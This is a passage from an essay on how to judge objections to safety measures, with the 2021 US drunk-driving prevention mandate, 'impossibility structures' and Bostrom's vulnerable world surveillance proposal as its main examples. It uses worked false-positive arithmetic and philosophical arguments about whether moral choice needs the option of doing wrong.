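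Clipper's critics correctly predicted that access built for the police is hard to restrict to the police. Many of them also objected because they distrusted their own government, but the 2024 intrusions are weak evidence for that objection because the intruders were foreign.

### Why famous cases mislead

These four cases can't show how often objectors are right, because people put cases on such lists after learning how they turned out. The same problem affects lists of objections that proved wrong, such as Gillray's cartoon of cows bursting out of vaccinated patients and the letters calling seat belts tyranny. Someone who knew only one kind of list might conclude that objectors are nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

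We remember foolish objections to successful measures because the measures are still with us. Anyone mocking resistance to a new device can easily find a quotation about trains or vaccines. Objections that stopped a bad measure leave much less to write about. Pennsylvania never passed a sterilization law, and the people Pennypacker's veto protected had no way of knowing that it had protected them. People who die because an objection stopped a good measure are just as hard to identify.

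An objection that improves a measure is also easy to misclassify. Airbags are a great success, so a historian who sorts whole measures into good and bad would count the warning about children as a false alarm. It would be better to count each claim separately, because "airbags will kill children" was true and is a different claim from "we should not have airbags."

Knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war in nineteenth-century India and told some of them how it had ended. Those he told judged that ending more likely than the other participants did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. A reader who knows that airbags killed children will therefore tend to think the danger was more obvious in 1984 than it was.

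The American swine flu programme of 1976 shows how hard it can be to set the outcome aside when judging an objection. After a new strain infected soldiers in New Jersey, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, because he thought officials should be careful about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine, and it seriously harmed or killed some of them.

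The adviser's colleagues had good reasons to disagree with him, even though he now looks wise. As far as they knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and in 1957 the flu had arrived before most of the vaccine reached patients. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, think the decision was not obviously wrong even with hindsight. To learn whether objectors see things that officials miss, we have to ask what each side could have known at the time.

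Judgements of value raise a similar problem. In 1927 eight of nine Supreme Court justices thought Virginia's sterilization law was acceptable. A historian who shared their views would have counted the objections to it as mistakes, whereas we have good reasons to count them as insights. But our grandchildren may think that some measures we now class as successes were bad, and they would then count the objections to those measures as correct.

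### How a useful signal can disappear

To estimate an objection's likelihood ratio, we have to count the measures that nobody objected to as well as the controversial ones. An example with invented numbers shows how badly a record of only controversial measures can mislead.

Suppose governments propose 100 measures, of which 30 are bad and 70 are good. Critics raise a certain objection against 18 of the bad measures (60%) and 7 of the good ones (10%), so the objection has a likelihood ratio of 6. Legislators look into the 25 measures that drew the objection and drop 15 of the 18 bad ones. Historians later study only the adopted measures. They also forget 35 of the good measures that drew no objection, because they were uncontroversial, but remember the bad ones because the harm caused a scandal.

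| Measures counted | Bad, with objection | Bad, without | Good, with objection | Good, without | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that governments proposed | 18 | 12 | 7 | 63 | 6 |
| Those that legislators adopted | 3 | 12 | 7 | 63 | 2 |
| Those that historians remember | 3 | 12 | 7 | 28 | 1 |

In the last row, the objection arose against 3 of 15 bad measures and 7 of 35 good ones, which is 20% of each, so it appears to carry no information about whether a measure is bad. Of the original 25 objections, 18 concerned bad measures. But the historians would know about only ten, seven of which concerned good measures, and might conclude that objectors are usually wrong.

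The objection seems useless in this example because legislators used it so well. Real legislators also drop good measures that meet objections, and those disappear from the record too. Selection can also make a worthless objection look useful. If critics object to 60% of good measures and 60% of bad ones, then publish a book about only the bad ones they opposed, the book will contain many cases in which they were right.

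### What a fair sample would require

A researcher who wanted a real estimate could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a place and period, and list every safety measure that anyone formally proposed there, including those that ministers withdrew or legislators defeated.
2. Draw measures from the list at random, without looking at how they turned out.
3. Record the objections from documents written before the outcome, and note whether each one claimed a right, made a prediction or expressed distrust. Record also when there were none.
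4. Have other people judge the measures without seeing the objections. They should consider costs and rights as well as lives, under standards they have written down in advance.
5. For measures that failed to pass, look at what happened in similar places that adopted them.
6. Compare how often each kind of objection arose against good and bad measures.

Drawing cases at random is practical. Researchers who compared American and European regulation listed nearly 3,000 risks and drew 100 at random, because earlier studies had relied on a few prominent cases. The fifth step is harder because, although we can compare British drivers with those in New South Wales, where police test drivers at random, the two places differ in many other ways.

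The fourth step can't remove disagreement about values. Judges who think adults may risk their own lives will class helmet laws as bad, while others will class them as good. The researcher could report a separate ratio for each view. If some kind of objection did well under both, that would be a stronger reason to listen to it than any list of famous cases.

### Two attempts to count

According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, the sociologist Allan Mazur came close to a fair sample of a related kind of case, warnings that a product or technology was dangerous. He used 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had described in 1977, rather than choosing his own examples. About a generation later, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings had been right and 13 wrong.

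Warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. A warning was also more likely to be true if it appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares. The amount and tone of press coverage made no difference. If the same holds for objections to safety measures, the flood of letters NHTSA received about the interlock showed how angry people were but was little evidence of whether they were right.

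Mazur's figure of 18 in 31 doesn't give a likelihood ratio for warnings in general, because Lawless's list leaves out products that people accepted without complaint and warnings that never became public controversies. Mazur's comparison between different kinds of warning is more useful because it doesn't depend on the missing products, though 31 cases is a small sample.

Hansen and Tickner examined the reverse complaint, that governments had regulated a danger that wasn't there. They collected 88 alleged examples and looked up the later science on each. The evidence indicated that the danger was real in about a third of them and was still uncertain in another third. In other cases, governments had never regulated. The claimed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, for instance, was false, but health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine. Only four cases met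 their definition of a false alarm that had led to regulation. One was the swine flu programme, and another was a 1977 American decision to require a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that seems not to matter in people.

Hansen and Tickner used a strict definition, which may make the record of people who complain of needless regulation look worse than it is. They counted a false alarm only if scientists later had high confidence that the danger did not exist. A critic who said that a rule cost far too much for the tiny risk it removed could have been right and still not appear among the four.

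Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized the original version of the study on different grounds, arguing that its criteria could classify even nonexistent risks as real, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but remain confident that their list contains few real false alarms. That seems likely, although Cox's criticism is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure of four.

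The list itself is a bigger problem, because most of the 88 cases came from a handful of works, several of them by critics of regulation. One of these works was *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, in which the advocacy group ACSH collected scares it had already decided were unfounded. The European Environment Agency, which published Hansen and Tickner's chapter, had earlier produced a volume with the opposite slant, containing only cases in which governments had ignored a warning and harm followed. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precautions but received no suitable ones.

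Hansen and Tickner's evidence supports the conclusion that most of these critics' best-known examples were poor ones, but not their broader conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. To learn how often precautionary rules are unnecessary, they would have had to start from a list of rules instead of a list of complaints, and include rules that never came into force. Pennypacker's veto could not have appeared among their 88 cases because it left no sterilization law for anyone to complain about.

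## Is making an offence impossible different from punishing it?

Even a fair sample of safety measures would include few that make an offence impossible. Governments usually tell people what to do and punish some of those who disobey. A parent in Leicester could refuse to have her baby vaccinated and pay the fine, but a new car in 1974 wouldn't start until the driver put on a seat belt. Some people who agree that an act should be a crime still object to a device that prevents it. Congress has ordered such a device for drunk driving.

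### Impossibility structures

The legal scholar Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, uses the term "impossibility structure" for a government mandate that makes an offence effectively impossible to commit, instead of punishing it afterwards. Such a mandate applies to everyone, whether or not a court has found them likely to offend. A law that puts an alcohol interlock in every new car is an impossibility structure, while a judge's order that a convicted drunk driver install one is ordinary crime control.

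A camera at a traffic light deters drivers who expect a fine, while a car that brakes by itself at a red light prevents the offence whatever the driver expects. Rich describes this as the difference between "shouldn't" and "can't". The benefit of Britain's 1967 breath tests faded as drivers learned how rarely police tested anyone. A device that tests every driver doesn't depend on people overestimating their chance of being tested. But a driver whose car won't move loses the option of breaking the law in an emergency and accepting the fine.

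Rich lists several benefits of making a crime impossible. It protects the victim and spares the offender and her family the effects of a prison sentence. The public saves money on police, trials and prisons. Police no longer have to choose whom to stop, so they can't choose unfairly. For drunk driving, this would remove one of Justice Stevens's worries about the Michigan checkpoint, that officers might detain a driver over a flushed face. People may also come to see an act as unacceptable once hardly anyone does it.

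His list of costs is longer. Nobody has a legal right to commit crimes, but people often put up with an overly broad law because police enforce it loosely. A speed limit forbids some driving that is safe, and a car that couldn't exceed the limit would prevent all of it.

Privacy suffers because a device has to examine lawful conduct to tell it apart from crime. A car that measured its driver's alcohol level every lunchtime could build a record of her drinking even if she never broke the law, and insurers and advertisers would want to see it. Once the device is in the car, somebody may want to add a location tracker.

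Breaking the law is sometimes useful. A man who is over the limit may be the only person able to drive his wife to hospital when she goes into labour. A court can excuse him afterwards, but an alcohol sensor in the car would stop him from driving whatever his reason. Other people break a law and then challenge it. Virginia convicted Mildred and Richard Loving under its ban on interracial marriage, and their appeal led the U.S. Supreme Court to strike down such bans in 1967.

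Rich also fears that impossibility structures would silence debate. Each public trial gives people an occasion to ask whether the law is just. When a device removes an option, people may not notice, or may not know that the government removed it. This danger is serious with internet filters, because users may never learn which pages a filter blocks, but much smaller with cars, as the angry letters of 1973 showed.

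No device will stop everybody. The people who get round it will tend to be the most determined offenders, and Rich warns that police may stop looking for them if they think the problem is solved.

### Rich's verdict on cars that detect alcohol

Rich applied this framework to the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, which NHTSA and carmakers have been developing since 2008. The system measures alcohol in the driver's breath or through the skin. Rich calls drunk driving "low hanging fruit" for an impossibility structure. The offence already involves a machine, the law defines it by a measurement, and governments forbid it mainly to protect other people.

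Rich describes a version of the system he could defend, though he never quite says that governments should require it. It would be precise and reliable, and mechanics would test it at each car's annual inspection. Strict rules would limit who could use the data. The government would pay for the system, because everyone benefits from safer roads and only a minority of drivers ever drive drunk. The system would also keep a record so that a driver it wrongly stopped could seek a remedy, though Rich recognizes that keeping no record would best protect privacy.

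Rich would set the cut-off slightly below the legal limit, so that small measurement errors would mostly stop drivers who were close to the limit anyway. This reverses the legal maxim that one wrongful conviction is worse than ten guilty people escaping punishment. He thinks the reversal is reasonable because losing the use of a car for an evening is much less serious than a conviction. That seems right for someone who can call a taxi, but less so for someone alone on a country road in winter.

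Rich is also wary of an emergency override. People who have been drinking are bad judges of what counts as an emergency. If each use alerted the police, a sober driver with a faulty sensor would face an uncomfortable wait for an officer, though she might still prefer that to a night in the car.

### The 2021 law and the "kill switch"

In November 2021 Congress gave the Department of Transportation three years to issue a rule requiring "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger cars. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, describes what the law will accept. A system may monitor how someone drives to identify whether she may be impaired, detect whether her blood alcohol has reached the legal limit, or do both. It must work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean that the driver doesn't have to do anything, such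 as blow into a tube. If it detects a problem, it must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

An alcohol sensor would enforce the existing legal limit. A system that monitors a driver's eyes and steering has to infer impairment from signs that tiredness, illness or disability can also cause, so it could stop people who have committed no offence.

The department missed its November 2024 deadline. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column for a conservative outlet, reports that there were still no regulations in late October 2026. The libertarian magazine Reason reports that NHTSA aims to finish the rule by 2027, but the agency's own report gives no date. The main obstacle is the technology. Rich had assumed a sensor precise to within 0.0003 percentage points of blood alcohol. NHTSA knows of no product on sale that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively, and says error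 rates near the legal limit are still unacceptably high.

Congress has also argued about whether to keep funding the rule. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment from Representative Thomas Massie that would have cut off the money (Hoodline, 2026). In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a spending bill that would block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026), though a committee vote cannot change the law by itself.

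Supporters of the rule point to the number of deaths. Alcohol-impaired driving killed 11,904 people in the United States in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026). Dingell and Lujan (2025), in *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, call the rule "one of the most significant opportunities in a generation to save lives". The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving reports in *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) that existing interlocks have blocked more than 5.7 million attempts to drive drunk. The devices therefore often keep a car from starting, but the figure doesn't measure how many crashes they prevented, and it may include several attempts by one driver in an evening.

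Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". In Motor1's *Mechanic Says New 'Kill Switch' Will Allow Government Access To Your Car*, a mechanic warned that the government would be able to shut off a car if its driver was impaired. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* (2026) both reject the popular version of this claim, that officials will be able to switch off cars from 2027. They are right about the date, because NHTSA hasn't even proposed a rule, and carmakers would need time to comply with one. They are also right about remote control, because the law describes a system that makes its own decision inside the car, and nothing in its definition gives officials a way to stop anyone.

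Other parts of the objection are accurate. The law does require cars to have a system that can prevent driving, and it will sometimes stop sober people from driving. The definition also does not limit what the system may record or transmit, and NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it still has to solve. NHTSA acknowledges that if a system detects impairment only after the car is moving, stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash. Someone who repeats the false claim about remote control may therefore still have good reasons to worry.

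The European Union has chosen a milder measure, which is not an impossibility structure because it only warns the driver. Since July 7, 2026, every new passenger car sold there has needed a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns her if she looks away for more than three to six seconds, depending on her speed. According to Reason, carmakers may let drivers turn the system off, but it must come back on at the next start. The system may keep only the data it needs to function, though Reason doubts that anyone has worked out how to enforce this.

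### How many stops would be mistakes?

Suppose that impaired drivers account for 1,000 of every million car starts. A device blocks 99% of those starts and mistakenly blocks 0.1% of starts by sober drivers. These figures are invented.

| | Impaired drivers | Sober drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Device stops the car | 990 | 999 |
| Device lets the car go | 10 | 998,001 |

About half of all stops are mistakes, 999 out of 1,989. The device is right about 999 of every 1,000 sober drivers, but sober drivers outnumber drunk ones so heavily that it produces about as many false alarms as correct stops. A sober driver who starts her car three times a day would get a false alarm about once a year.

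The real proportion of impaired drivers may be lower. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800. At that rate, nearly two-thirds of the same device's stops would be mistakes. NHTSA warns that even 99.9% accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. If 99.9% accuracy means one error in every thousand trips, the total would be about 227 million, so NHTSA's estimate seems too low.

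A high share of mistakes doesn't by itself make the device a bad idea. NHTSA estimates that alcohol is a cause of 94% of crashes that involve a driver over the limit. With about 12,000 deaths a year in such crashes and 127 million impaired trips, alcohol causes roughly one death for every 11,000 impaired trips. In the invented example, the device would prevent one death for about every 11,000 sober drivers it wrongly stopped. If each of those drivers lost an hour, together they would lose about fifteen months for each death prevented.

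Most people would probably accept that exchange if delay were the only drawback. But some of those drivers would miss a shift or be stranded somewhere dangerous, and some of the impaired drivers would borrow an older car. As with breath tests, drivers would also notice the device's mistakes far more than the crashes it prevented.

A second test could help a great deal if errors were random. If the device stopped only drivers who failed twice, it would still stop 980 of the 1,000 impaired drivers, but only about one of the 999,000 sober ones. In practice, many errors would have lasting causes, such as a broken sensor or a drunk passenger's breath, and would recur on the second test. Some people might then fail repeatedly while most drivers never had any trouble, so NHTSA should consider how errors are spread among drivers as well as how common they are.

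### Does moral choice need the option of doing wrong?

Some philosophers would object even to a device that made no mistakes. Emrys Westacott's essay *Does Surveillance Make Us Morally Better?* (2010) draws on Immanuel Kant's view that an action has moral worth only if someone does it because it is right. A shopkeeper who gives honest change only to keep his customers does the right thing but earns no moral credit. Applied to cars, the argument goes roughly as follows:

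1. An action has moral worth only if the person does it because it is right.
2. People learn to act in this way by facing temptations and resisting them.
3. If a car won't start for a drunk driver, she doesn't have to resist the temptation to drive it.
4. So the device takes away a chance to act well, and many such devices might weaken her ability to do so.

Westacott imagines one college that watches its exams with cameras and another that trusts its students not to cheat. Many people would rather study at the college that trusts them, even if a few of its students get away with cheating.

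The legal scholar Roger Brownsword has a similar concern. He uses the term "technological management" for designing places and products so that people can't break the rules. He worries less about any single device than about a society in which design gradually replaces rules. Its members might stop asking what they ought to do, because they would only need to know what they could do.

Much of this argument counts equally against punishment. On Kant's view, a driver who takes a taxi because she fears arrest earns no more moral credit than one whose car wouldn't start. Kant still thought that law should govern outward conduct whatever people's motives, and that the state may use force to stop someone from violating another person's freedom.

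A threat of punishment leaves the choice open, so some people can still refrain for the right reason. This may also be possible when a device prevents the offence. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has been longing to see. The man stays gladly and by choice, although he couldn't have left. Similarly, a woman who leaves her car at the pub because she thinks drunk driving is wrong acts for a good reason, even if a device would have kept the car from starting.

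Keeping the wrong option available also exposes someone to harm. A pedestrian has not agreed to risk her life so that drivers can practise self-control. Cheating in an exam does far less harm, which helps to explain why Westacott's trusting college is attractive. The argument from moral choice is therefore stronger against a seat belt interlock, which mainly protects the person it restrains, than against an alcohol sensor.

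The fourth step is a prediction about character, and there is a little evidence on it. Rich points out that a person who knows about a device can attempt the offence and rely on the device to stop her if necessary. Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy (2004) reviewed studies of convicted drunk drivers for the Cochrane Collaboration. Drivers with interlocks reoffended less while the devices were in their cars, but the benefit disappeared after the devices were removed. The drivers seem to have learned little from the interlocks, but they didn't clearly reoffend more than drivers who had never had one. People who would never have driven drunk might respond differently.

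Brownsword's concern about accumulation still holds after these replies, because one device leaves people with plenty of other temptations to resist, while a thousand devices might not. In later work, though, he accepts technological management as a way to protect the basic conditions on which human life and choice depend.

### Laws that changed because people broke them

In *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that societies need some people to break the law. He describes how opinion changed on homosexuality and cannabis, which were both once illegal and widely condemned. A few people broke the law in private and found that it did no harm. They formed communities, then political movements, and eventually the laws changed. Schneier thinks those movements would never have formed if the police had been able to catch everyone at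 the start. He suggests that Prohibition might have lasted to this day if officials in the 1920s had had modern surveillance.

Schneier's argument about surveillance counts even more strongly against making an offence impossible, because punishment at least leaves people who can testify about the law. The journalist Peter Wildeblood went to prison for homosexual offences in 1954, then gave evidence to a British government committee that recommended legalizing private homosexual acts between men. Parliament did so for England and Wales in 1967. If the state had made those acts impossible, the committee could not have heard from anyone like him.

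Reform doesn't always depend on people breaking the law, though. In 1948 California's Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on interracial marriage after an official refused a couple a marriage licence and they sued. People can also learn from places where an act is legal. A reader of Schneier's essay pointed out that Colorado legalized cannabis after more than a decade of heavy surveillance following the September 11, 2001 attacks. He suspected that officials had more important things to do than catch cannabis smokers. If so, reformers need some slack in enforcement, but they may not need secrecy.

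Schneier's argument gives little reason to keep drunk driving possible. People have broken that law millions of times, and we have learned from this that drunk drivers kill people. People still disagree about where the limit should be, but researchers can study that in driving simulators or by comparing states, as they did after Utah lowered its limit. The argument matters much more for devices that would enforce laws about private conduct between consenting adults, because those are the laws later generations have most often regretted.

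A critic might answer that an alcohol sensor would make those other devices more likely. Rich also worries that if the sensor worked well and bothered few people, the public might look less carefully at the next proposal. The obvious reply is that slippery-slope fears apply to almost all law enforcement. A government can use police officers, prisons and fingerprint files to enforce bad laws as well as good ones, and few people would abolish them for that reason. Because the complaint fits good and bad measures alike, its likelihood ratio is close to one, and it does little to show whether a particular measure is bad.

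To make the complaint more informative, the critic has to explain why this particular device makes the next step easier, which she can sometimes do. A sensor that measures only alcohol is hard to use for anything else, whereas a camera that watches a driver's face could be adapted to new uses by changing its software, at very little extra cost. By this test, the European camera is a more worrying precedent than an American alcohol sensor would be, even though only the sensor could stop the car.

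### Preventing catastrophe by watching everyone

Nick Bostrom, who devised the reversal test with Ord, takes prevention to its extreme in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if they had been easy to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and an electric current. His argument about technologies of this kind goes roughly like this:

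1. If people keep inventing things, some invention may eventually let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.
2. Among billions of people, there will always be a few who want to do so.
3. Punishing them afterwards would come too late, and some of them wouldn't fear punishment.
4. So civilization would survive only if governments could stop almost every attempt in advance.

Bostrom illustrates the last step with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software examines the recordings, and officials respond if someone seems to be building a weapon. He does not propose introducing this now, and his claim is conditional on there being a black ball in the urn. He also warns that such a system could help a tyrant stay in power.

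Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people would use such a weapon, and that each year the system identifies 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Officials would have to investigate about 8 million innocent people to find 990 attackers, and ten would escape. A city that can tolerate a device missing ten impaired drivers in a million starts could not survive even one of these attackers, so officials would be under great pressure to make the system flag more people and to accept many more false accusations.

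The economist Robin Hanson responded to the argument in 2018 that a world government strong enough to prevent every attack would expose everyone to that government's own mistakes. In a divided world, one country can adopt a disastrous policy and the others may survive. Bryan Caplan had argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian states are less stable when their people can see freer and richer countries abroad. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, so it might last far longer.

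In *Democratising Risk*, Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021) criticise researchers who study global catastrophes for assuming that nobody can stop dangerous technologies from arriving. Their criticism has some force here, because a government that could watch everyone on Earth could presumably watch a much smaller number of laboratories. Bostrom favours slowing the most dangerous research but doubts that this would be enough, because a single failure could be fatal.

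Most people probably recoil from the freedom tag at once. Greene's argument implies that intuition deserves the least trust in cases like this. Nobody has lived in a world where any neighbour could destroy a city, and few people feel much difference between a million deaths and a billion. Experience can't correct us either, because if a century passes without a catastrophe, we can't tell whether the danger was small or we were lucky, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to learn from it.

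But the reaction may be a judgement about what officials do when they can watch everybody, and have little to do with the odds of catastrophe. People have a great deal of experience of such surveillance. East Germany's secret police kept files on millions of citizens and used what they learned to ruin careers and marriages. Intuitions about this danger are therefore well informed. They may even be too mild, because nobody has experienced a police state that covers the world and cannot end. Every police state so far has had borders, and people outside them who were free to object.

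So horror at total surveillance is good evidence that it would be dangerous, but it hardly helps us judge whether the alternative would be worse. Testing the system first is sensible for breath tests and alcohol sensors, but it wouldn't settle this question either, because the people running a worldwide trial could stop anyone from ending it.

Narrower measures are easier to test and reverse. For example, many companies that make DNA to order already check whether customers are asking for parts of dangerous viruses. These checks burden some laboratories but don't require watching anyone else. A person horrified by the freedom tag can consistently support them, and those who accept Bostrom's argument have good reason to find out how much such checks can achieve before considering anything close to a panopticon.
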